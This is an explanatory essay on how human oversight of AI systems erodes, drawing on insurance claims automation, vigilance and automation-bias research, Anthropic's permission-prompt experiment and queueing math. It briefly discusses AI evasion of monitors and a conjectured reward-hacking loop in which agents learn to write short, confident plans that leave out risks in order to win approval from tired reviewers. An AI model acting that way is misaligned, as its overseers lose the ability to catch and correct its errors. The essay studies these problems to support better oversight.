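# How human oversight erodes as AI systems are built into critical functions and connected to each other

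## What human oversight requires and what counts as its erosion

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and can stop, correct or override it. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use it as a safeguard when they hand decisions to software, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Human oversight erodes when this safeguard weakens, which can happen even if the written procedure doesn't change.

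Take an imaginary insurance office that handles small household claims. At the start an adjuster reads each claim, looks at the photographs and the policy, and decides. Every evening a finance clerk goes down the list of approved payments and releases the money. Then the office buys an AI recommender, which reads the file first and proposes an amount. The adjuster still decides, now with a number already on the screen. A year later the office lets the system approve claims under $500 by itself, since the adjusters were agreeing with it on nearly all of them. The year after that, the IT department connects the claims system directly to the payment system so that customers get their money within minutes, and the evening list disappears. For a claim of $240, the human part of the process has changed like this:

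| Stage | Last person to read the file | Last person able to stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster decides alone | Adjuster | Finance clerk |
| AI system recommends | Adjuster, with the proposed amount in view | Finance clerk |
| AI system approves small claims | Nobody | Finance clerk, who sees a name and an amount |
| Direct link to payments | Nobody | Nobody (a manager sees weekly totals afterwards) |

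Before approval became automatic, the finance clerk gave a second look to claims an adjuster had already read. Now the clerk is the only person involved between the system's approval and the payment, but still has the same job title and works from the same list, without the claim file.

Real insurers build chains of this kind. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Nemo consists of seven AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent monitors data security. Three others check the customer's cover, the weather on the day and signs of fraud. A payout agent then calculates the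 amount, and an audit agent summarizes the other agents' decisions. Together they form a pipeline, a chain of automated steps in which each acts on the output of the one before. At the end, a claims professional makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to that final review.

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act without a person's approval. Nemo, for example, pays nothing until a person says yes. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. The US Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In semi-automatic mode, it will not fire unless the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it proceeds unless the operator overrides it (Singh, 2025). An operator who does nothing therefore prevents the engagement in the first mode and allows it in the second.

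How much a human on the loop can do depends heavily on how much time they have to intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential statement of these categories for weapons, counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited. It cites Peter Singer, who writes about robotic warfare, as saying that the operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has half a second to overrule the machine. Companies also use the labels loosely. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* defines "human-in-the-loop" oversight as designated people who monitor the use of AI and can intervene, which describes a human on the loop. A firm that uses the labels this way could switch between the two arrangements without changing its written policy.

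Engineers call both arrangements supervisory control. A computer reads the sensors and adjusts the process on its own, while a person gives it occasional instructions and receives its reports. The computer may run continuously while the operator checks in and changes the settings when that seems necessary, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. In both cases, the operator gets most of their knowledge of the process through the computer.

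The spoiled food example is low-risk because a wrong payment of $240 annoys somebody and an accountant can correct it. The stakes are higher in a critical function, which is an activity whose failure causes serious harm to many people or is hard to reverse, such as medical care, payments or power supply.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Oversight is effective if it would catch and stop a harmful error in time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they count a supervisor as effective if and only if the supervisor meets four conditions for reliably averting a risk. The supervisor must have causal power (some action open to them would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and that action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting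 intentions (they want to carry it out). Any of these conditions can fail while the supervisor's formal role stays the same.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with what the authors call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the organisation ignores by default. Advisers in Polish job centres came close to lacking it between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support, and the advisers had the authority to change the result. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor on automated decisions, excessive workloads and poor training left the advisers little room to use that authority. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides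 because they feared scrutiny from above.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose well, not knowing everything. The finance clerk in the imaginary office has causal power, because the clerk can hold any payment, but almost no epistemic access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. Nemo's design raises the same issue in a mild form. A claims professional who reads only the audit agent's summary learns what the agents concluded, but would also have to open the claim and the policy to have some basis for disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues note that even a reviewer with the full file may read it differently after seeing the machine's answer, because people then focus more on the facts that fit it.

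In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Since the operator cannot follow the computer's steps in real time, they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That seems too strong for a spoiled-food claim, where a person can read the whole file in a few minutes, but her point is much harder to dismiss when the system weighs more data than anyone could read.

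Self-control, in this technical sense, is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Illness, lack of sleep and the work itself can all remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. The EDPS describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the distraction impaired the driver's ability to act in time. It also faulted Uber because its system did too little to ensure that the driver was supervising the car, so the lapse was partly due to the system's design. A long run of near-identical approval requests can also wear down self-control, an effect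 called approval fatigue.

Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to see from outside. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' own income reports with tax data and issued debt notices when the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigators later found that many had processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS reads this as a failure of intentions alone, because staff could in theory have understood and overridden the output but management had given them a reason not to. Smaller pressures can have the same effect. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a wrong output stand.

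Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, if an organisation takes away a reviewer's power to change the result but leaves the reviewer's name on the form, it can still blame the reviewer even though the reviewer is not responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but lack the agency to do it.

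### The share of errors that supervision stops

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough for a given setting. A rough number helps. An error made by the system does no harm if a person examines the action in question, recognises the error and stops it in time. Multiplying the chances of these three events gives

share of errors stopped = coverage × detection rate × intervention rate

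Coverage is the share of the system's actions that a person examines. The detection rate is the share of examined errors that the reviewer recognises as errors, and the intervention rate is the share of recognised errors that the reviewer stops before they do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers examine 60% of actions, recognise half of the errors among them, and stop 90% of those they recognise:

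60% × 50% × 90% = 27%

Out of 1,000 errors, reviewers look at 600, recognise 300 and stop 270, so 730 go through. None of the three rates (60% reviewed, 50% of those recognised, 90% of those stopped) looks alarming by itself, and a manager could truthfully report that staff review most cases and stop nine out of ten of the errors they find. But the share of all errors stopped is the product of the three rates, so it can never exceed the lowest of them. Reviewers who cannot intervene stop no errors, even if they detect every one.

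The four conditions affect these factors. Gaube and colleagues connect monitoring with epistemic access: the relevant signs of trouble have to be available, and the supervisor has to notice them and interpret them correctly. They connect intervention with causal power, which requires the supervisor to have authority, skill and willingness, and an action to be feasible in the time left. Coverage depends mostly on staffing and how the organisation has arranged the work. In the imaginary office after automatic approval, coverage of small claims is still nominally 100%, since the finance clerk sees every line of the list, but the detection rate is close to zero for anything but an absurd amount.

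The three factors affect one another. Suppose the manager in the example hears about the 27% and orders staff to examine every action, with no new hires. Each case now gets 60% of the time it got before. If the detection rate falls from 50% to 25% as a result, the office stops 100% × 25% × 90% = 22.5% of errors, which is less than before. Detection also affects intervention, because when a reviewer recognises an error late, it is often too late to stop it.

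The formula assumes that errors are as common among the examined actions as among the rest, but many systems send their doubtful cases to people. If a filter sends reviewers 10% of the claims and these contain 60% of the errors, the formula should use 60% instead of 10%. The formula also ignores false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything stops every error they see but makes the service useless, so the share of errors stopped means little without a count of the good decisions that reviewers block.

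The formula also covers only oversight that acts before harm occurs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study results over weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Allianz's dashboards are systemic oversight. They compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, which may prevent future mistakes but cannot reverse payments already made.

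### Erosion, open automation and evasion

Erosion is a fall in the share of harmful errors that oversight would stop, while the oversight still exists on paper. It ends in nominal oversight, which a procedure or law prescribes but which would seldom catch or stop anything. Oversight can also be nominal from the start. Nothing in the accounts of the Polish job centres and Robodebt suggests that the human check ever worked well, so they illustrate how the conditions fail but are weaker evidence that a working check decays.

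Openly deciding to automate a task is different from letting oversight erode. In its German pet insurance business, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* explains that privacy notices tell customers this may happen and that staff regularly check samples. Whether or not this is wise, Allianz chose it and announced it, so no one is led to believe that an employee has read each invoice.

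A step counts as erosion if it removes a human check that nobody knowingly chose to give up. Every step in the imaginary office involved a decision, since managers bought the recommender, set the $500 limit and paid for the direct link. If they set the limit knowing that nobody would read those files any more, and said so, that step was open automation. But nobody decided that the finance clerk should become the only human check, without the facts needed to perform it. Nor did anyone consider the loss of that check when the evening list disappeared, because the IT department saw the list as a delay. Real cases will often combine open automation and erosion.

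Erosion also differs from evasion, in which an AI system avoids supervision, for instance by hiding an action from the people who monitor it. Evasion requires a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users do not want, but erosion does not. The claims recommender can follow its instructions faithfully while its reviewers stop reading the cases. The two problems need different remedies, since testing the model for hidden aims will not reveal that its reviewers have four seconds per case. Erosion also makes evasion easier, because a check that has become too weak to catch ordinary mistakes is no better at catching a system that works around it.

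Recent work on AI agents describes how oversight can erode without anyone intending it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing agents makes people worse overseers, and warns that training may reinforce the degraded oversight in a feedback loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their reviewers can follow. By this definition, saturation can be under way long before a failure gets past the reviewers.

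An office's ordinary records will not necessarily show that oversight has eroded. Suppose a claims system makes errors on 2 claims in every 1,000. It will make 20 errors over 10,000 claims, and reviewers who catch 27% of errors will catch about five of them. If their oversight erodes until they catch only 5%, they will catch one. The manager sees corrections drop from five to one, which would also happen if the system had improved.

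## Why reviewers stop noticing errors when a system is usually right

Reviewers of a dependable system tend to miss errors they would recognise if they were looking for them. Psychologists have found four effects behind this, which they mostly study separately. Attention fades during a long watch, people monitor a machine less closely when it performs consistently, a machine's suggestion sways their judgement, and people searching for something overlook it more often when it rarely appears. Each effect can lower the share of errors caught even when reviewers check every output. The classic experiments used radar-like displays, cockpit gauges and X-ray images, and a large recent one used requests from an AI agent.

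### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that Norman Mackworth was given the job of finding out why in 1943. He built a test that reproduced the long wait for signals in a laboratory.

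Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they later found it in experiments on a wide range of tasks. At least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

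A half-hour break restored performance completely. Participants also improved sharply after a mid-session phone call encouraging them to try harder, though the encouragement itself may have contributed little. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, counts the call as an interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another version of the experiment, Mackworth told participants to be on high alert while an aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone, which also made no difference.

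A lower hit rate does not have to mean that people see less. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart real signals and ordinary events are in the observer's impression of them. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports it. Suppose that ordinary events make an impression of 0 on average and real signals an impression of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so that d′ = 2. Three observers would then do as follows:

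| Observer | d′ | Reports any impression above | Signals caught | False alarms on ordinary events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to report | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to tell signals apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The reluctant observer and the less able one both miss half of the signals, so they can be distinguished only by their false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises vigilance research for relying on single measures, such as the detection rate, that hide this difference.

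Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the decrement comes from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. That year Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. One proposed explanation for the difference is that sensitivity falls more when events come quickly, but Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged this. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both hits and false alarms. Hemmerich and colleagues cite two follow-up studies in which only a shift in response bias and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decrement.

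A stricter criterion for flagging requests can be a sensible response to experience for a reviewer of an AI system. A person who has seen 500 harmless requests is right to expect the next one to be harmless, but the same expectation lets a harmful one through.

### People watch a steady machine less closely

Mackworth's basic test gave people only one task, but most reviewers have other work too. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In the experiment, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the gauges for them.

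*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on four gauges. The software normally detected and corrected them. When it failed to, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. For half of one group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. For a second group, the software switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone that the software was imperfect and instructed them to catch whatever it missed.

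The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks the group with constant software caught significantly fewer of the software's failures. After the fourth block, the group with changeable software was catching more than 80%, while the other group's rate stayed low. The experimenters then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved, since it now had to find every fault by itself, but still did not catch up.

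This is automation complacency, reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable. In this experiment, people became complacent because the software behaved the same way in every block. The experimenters had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and then stop revising it. People with the 56% software were no more alert than people with the 88% software, so the result doesn't show that people watch a 99% reliable system less than a 90% reliable one. The experimenters suspected that complacency would also limit performance at 99% reliability or more, but they did not test it.

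Complacency also depended on whether people had other tasks. When Parasuraman and colleagues asked people only to monitor the gauges, the participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. In the imaginary insurance office, an adjuster who only checks the recommender's proposals might therefore do better than one who checks them between phone calls.

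Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### A suggestion changes how people judge the evidence

The recommender has been reliable for months, so a complacent adjuster does not open the photographs. Another adjuster opens them, sees a scorched carpet that does not fit the proposed amount, and approves the amount anyway. The second adjuster shows automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Errors of omission overlap with complacency.

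Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid and half relied on the flight instruments alone. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the response rate of the students with the aid was far below that of the students without it. The aid gave students extra information, but they may have treated it as a replacement for looking at the instruments, in which case they could only do as well as the aid.

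The students worked in a basic simulator and had little to lose, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds automation bias in experts as well, and concludes that training and instructions do not prevent it. The bias also affects teams, so a second reviewer who sees the same suggestion may not be much of a safeguard. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention, which would explain why it is often hard to tell which one caused a particular mistake.

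### Searchers miss what they seldom find

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and changed only the share of images that contained a target. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a skipped step on Mackworth's clock is over in a second, but a screening image stays in view until the searcher moves on. People still miss rare targets even though they have all the time they want. One explanation is habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes searchers who get used to answering "nothing there", give that answer faster and faster, and sometimes give it before they have found a target in front of them.

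Real screening often involves even rarer targets. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards. It also calls the effect particularly stubborn, although the 2025 study reduced it by motivating people and by giving them false feedback.

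An AI system that improves makes its own errors rarer, so its reviewers end up in the same position as the baggage screeners. Using Wolfe's percentages, take 1,000 images:

| Images with a target | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 7% | 35 |
| 10 (1%) | 30% | 3 |

Far fewer targets get through in the second case, so a better system can make the overall process safer even while its reviewers get worse at catching them. But if reviewers still missed only 7% of targets, the expected number missed would be 0.7, and the real number is about four times higher. A safety case that applies a detection rate measured on common errors to rare ones will be too optimistic in the same way.

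### Approval requests from a coding agent

Software developers who work with AI agents meet all four conditions at once. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on the developer's computer. In manual mode, it stops at permission prompts, where a person must approve one action before the agent carries it out. A session can last for hours, nearly all the requests are harmless, each arrives as a proposal from the agent, and the developer is thinking about the project.

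Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who were told only that it was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no consequences because only the text had changed.

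The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

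| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, and about 5% of those it missed. If Anthropic had blocked every command that either the person or the check caught, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%.

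Testers also did worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which resembles Mackworth's curve, but the cause could equally be complacency or the rarity of dangerous commands, and the experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

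The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to show it. If the timing was random, the comparison is fair as long as the early and late groups contain the same mix of people. But testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, in which case part of the fall is due to differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

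The artificial environment probably affects the 13.6% more than anything else. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, reasonably assuming that a test environment is disposable. Coverage was 100%, since every prompt went to a person, but the experiment measured only the product of the detection rate and the intervention rate. It cannot show how many testers missed the danger and how many saw it but still approved. Developers at work have more to lose, and they know which folders hold the only copy of something.

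Other features of the test push the result in the opposite direction. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's mistake can look ordinary, such as a routine clean-up command aimed at the wrong folder. So 13.6% could be too low or too high as an estimate for real work. The decline over the session is less affected by the test conditions, because early and late prompts appeared in the same environment. They could still have contributed to it, since each harmless prompt gives a tester more reason to think that nothing in the environment matters.

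Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. It does not report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Without those rates, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from being better at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones and how much from blocking more commands of every kind. Still, the gap is very large, and Anthropic's records of real sessions point in the same direction, though people could choose at that time whether to use the check. It would be surprising if ordinary developers blocked most dangerous commands after an afternoon of answering prompts, and nothing in the older research suggests that they would.

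### What an approval rate can and cannot show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval unless we also know how many of the requests deserved approval.

Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are for dangerous commands, and both approve 970. The first rejects all 10 dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones that weren't what they wanted. The second rejects 30 at random without reading them, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous commands, or 3% of them. Their approval rates are identical, so we can only tell them apart if we know which commands were dangerous. This is why the experiment with planted commands is better evidence of whether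 reviewers catch dangerous commands than the 97% approval rate.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are probably not simply in the habit of agreeing with the agent. A plan describes what the agent intends to do for the whole task, so the developer can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt shows only one command. To judge whether it is safe to run, the developer has to work out what it will do to files and systems that may not be on the screen.

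A survey of developers supports the idea that people are better at judging whether an agent is doing what they wanted than whether its actions are risky. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in. The most common reason, which 65% chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

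The difference between plans and prompts has other possible explanations. Plans come up occasionally, whereas prompts can come up dozens or hundreds of times a day, and plans may contain more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan also often just means asking for a different one, so many of the 39% are probably matters of taste rather than safety. A developer who sends back a plan because it uses the wrong software library has read it, but might not have noticed a security hole in it. People do seem to engage more with a question about their own goals, but testing whether they also catch more of the dangerous errors that way would require planting errors in plans.

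### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who review code carefully are almost as likely as others to say they often approve agents' actions without close review, which suggests that inattention is not simply a matter of character. Wu and colleagues compared the two habits in the same people, using answers from August and September 2026. Of 202 developers, 105 said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said that they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%).

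The difference between 61% and 67% is not statistically significant, but the two habits could still be related. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful code reviewers could have less than half the odds of waving actions through that everyone else has, or somewhat higher odds. The survey does show that many people who say they are careful with code also say they are less careful with actions.

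Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the code it writes. An agent can send a file of passwords to an outside server and still produce a flawless program, so a reviewer who reads every line will find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often approved the reading of secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet and other outside services. These were the lowest and highest figures among the seven types of action. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble checking afterwards.

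Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because heavy users hear more stories and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are correlations from a single survey, and these developers may watch their agents in other ways and interrupt when something looks wrong.

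Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to wave through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but developers who are already careful may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

All of these figures are self-reports from volunteers, and the 61% needs particular care because it includes anyone who often approves even one type of action without close review. That can be reasonable. Someone whose agent installs the same well-known package every morning has little to gain from studying the request. Wu and colleagues make the same point and call this a habit rather than a mistake. They leave for future work the hypothesis that people review less closely as requests accumulate during a session. Anthropic's experiment already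 gives that hypothesis some support, with the reservations above.

### When approvals become training data

A reviewer's inattention affects the decision at hand, and it could also affect later versions of the system, because developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe how this might turn into a feedback loop.

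Suppose a coding agent writes two kinds of plan. One is long and mentions that a step might delete customer records. The other is short and confident, and omits the risk. An alert reviewer reads the first plan and asks for changes, while a tired one approves the second after a glance. If the agent's developer treats approval as a sign of success, training makes the short, confident kind more common. Reviewers then see fewer warnings and approve faster, which reinforces the short plans further. This can happen even if the developer wants correct, properly checked work, because training rewards approval instead.

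AI researchers call this sort of thing reward hacking: a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. Here the weak spot in the measure would be the human reviewer. Mitchell and her co-authors label the loop "potential", and the support for its links is uneven:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate | Experimental evidence, from the vigilance studies and Anthropic's test |
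| Developers use approvals to train or evaluate agents | Partial evidence: training on human feedback is common, and companies track user disapproval, but this does not establish that clicks on permission prompts feed into training |
| Training favours outputs that are easy to approve | Evidence by analogy, from chatbots that flatter their users |
| Such outputs make reviewers less careful | Partial evidence: people mistake fluent wording or the presence of citations for accuracy |
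| The cycle repeats and oversight gets steadily worse | Conjecture |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which language models validated users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so most. If people reward agreement in a conversation, they may well reward a reassuring plan from an agent. But an agent's plan eventually has visible results. A program that deletes customer records will produce complaints, and a company that also trains its agent on whether the program works has a training signal that pushes against the reassuring style. That signal is weaker the longer the damage takes to appear, and it may be close to nothing for an error that surfaces a year later.

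Some evidence suggests that approval is a poor measure of whether work was checked. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Training that counted those approvals as successes would partly reward code that its reviewers did not fully understand. However, AI developers increasingly train models on ratings from other AI models instead of from people. Mitchell and her co-authors mention this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem, but it also means that careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

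A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired ones. Fresh reviewers could then look for planted errors in both agents' plans. If they caught fewer in the second agent's plans, that would be the first real evidence for the conjecture. In a working system, it would be easier to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewer shows more signs of fatigue, as Mitchell and her co-authors propose.

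## What happens to review when decisions outnumber reviewers

Even a fully attentive reviewer needs time for each case, so a team can review only so many cases in a day. An insurer can double the number of claims its AI system handles by paying for more computing, but this doesn't give its reviewers any more time.

Suppose six reviewers each work on cases for seven hours a day, which gives them 2,520 minutes in total. At four minutes per case, 600 cases take 2,400 minutes, or 95% of the time available. Then the system starts to produce 1,200 cases a day and the office hires nobody. The reviewers can either read every case in 2.1 minutes each or keep to four minutes and read only 630 cases, about half of them.

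Which option catches more errors depends on what happens during those four minutes. If a reviewer needs two minutes to open a file and read the claim, and can only find errors afterwards by comparing the claim with the photographs, a 2.1-minute review leaves six seconds for the comparison. The team would then catch many more errors by giving half of the cases the full four minutes. If most errors are obvious within the first minute, shorter reviews of every case catch more. Shorter reviews also let the office still truthfully tell customers that a person reviews every case.

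### Why delay rises steeply near full capacity

An office at 95% of capacity falls behind when cases arrive in a burst, even though it has enough time for all of its work overall and may appear to be coping. Reviewers who run out of work on a quiet morning cannot save the idle minutes for later, so they have to clear a burst in the spare time that comes after it. A reviewer at 95% has three spare minutes an hour. Ten extra cases at four minutes each add 40 minutes of work, which takes that reviewer 800 minutes to clear, or almost two working days. A reviewer at 80% needs 200 minutes.

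Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for the simplest case: one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that also vary at random around an average. Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. In the long run,

average time in the system = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The time in the system includes both the wait and the review itself. For reviews that take four minutes on average:

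| Utilisation | Multiple of the review time | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 400 minutes |

Going from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to the workload, but a case takes four times as long.

Cases wait much less time when six reviewers share one queue, because each case goes to whoever is free first. Under the same assumptions, the average wait before review still rises nearly sevenfold, from just under two minutes at 80% of capacity to about 12 minutes at 95%. Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing. If the office with 1,200 cases a day requires four minutes for each, the backlog grows by 570 cases a day. After five days, 2,850 cases are waiting, which is more than four days of work even if no new cases arrive.

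The formula also shows why people in a busy office are tempted to cut back on review. When the single reviewer is at 95% utilisation, cases spend 80 minutes in the system. If the average review drops from four minutes to three, utilisation falls to about 71% and the time in the system falls by almost nine-tenths, to about ten minutes. If one case in five skips review instead, the time falls to about 17 minutes.

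When an office cuts the time spent on each review, customers and managers notice the shorter delay the same day. The extra missed errors turn up weeks later or never, and are hard to trace to the shorter reviews. An office can cut review time several times without anyone deciding that review matters less.

### What a sample can catch

The office could also check a random sample instead of trying to read every case. A 5% sample of 1,200 cases is 60. One reviewer could spend seven minutes on each, or the whole team could divide them up and spend 42 minutes on each.

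Sampling is a poor way to catch any particular error. If reviewers check 5% of cases and recognise half of the errors they examine, they have a 2.5% chance of catching a given error. Sampling works better on errors that repeat. If the system makes the same kind of mistake 20 times, the chance that reviewers miss all 20 is 0.975^20, or about 60%, so they have a 40% chance of catching at least one. With 100 such errors, that chance rises to 92%.

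This calculation assumes that a reviewer has a fresh 50% chance of catching each error they examine, which is often too optimistic. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain policy excludes flood damage will miss that mistake every time. Suppose that reviewers always recognise half of the *kinds* of error and never recognise the other half. The chance of catching at least one of 20 errors of the same kind is then 32%, and it can't exceed 50% however often the error is repeated.

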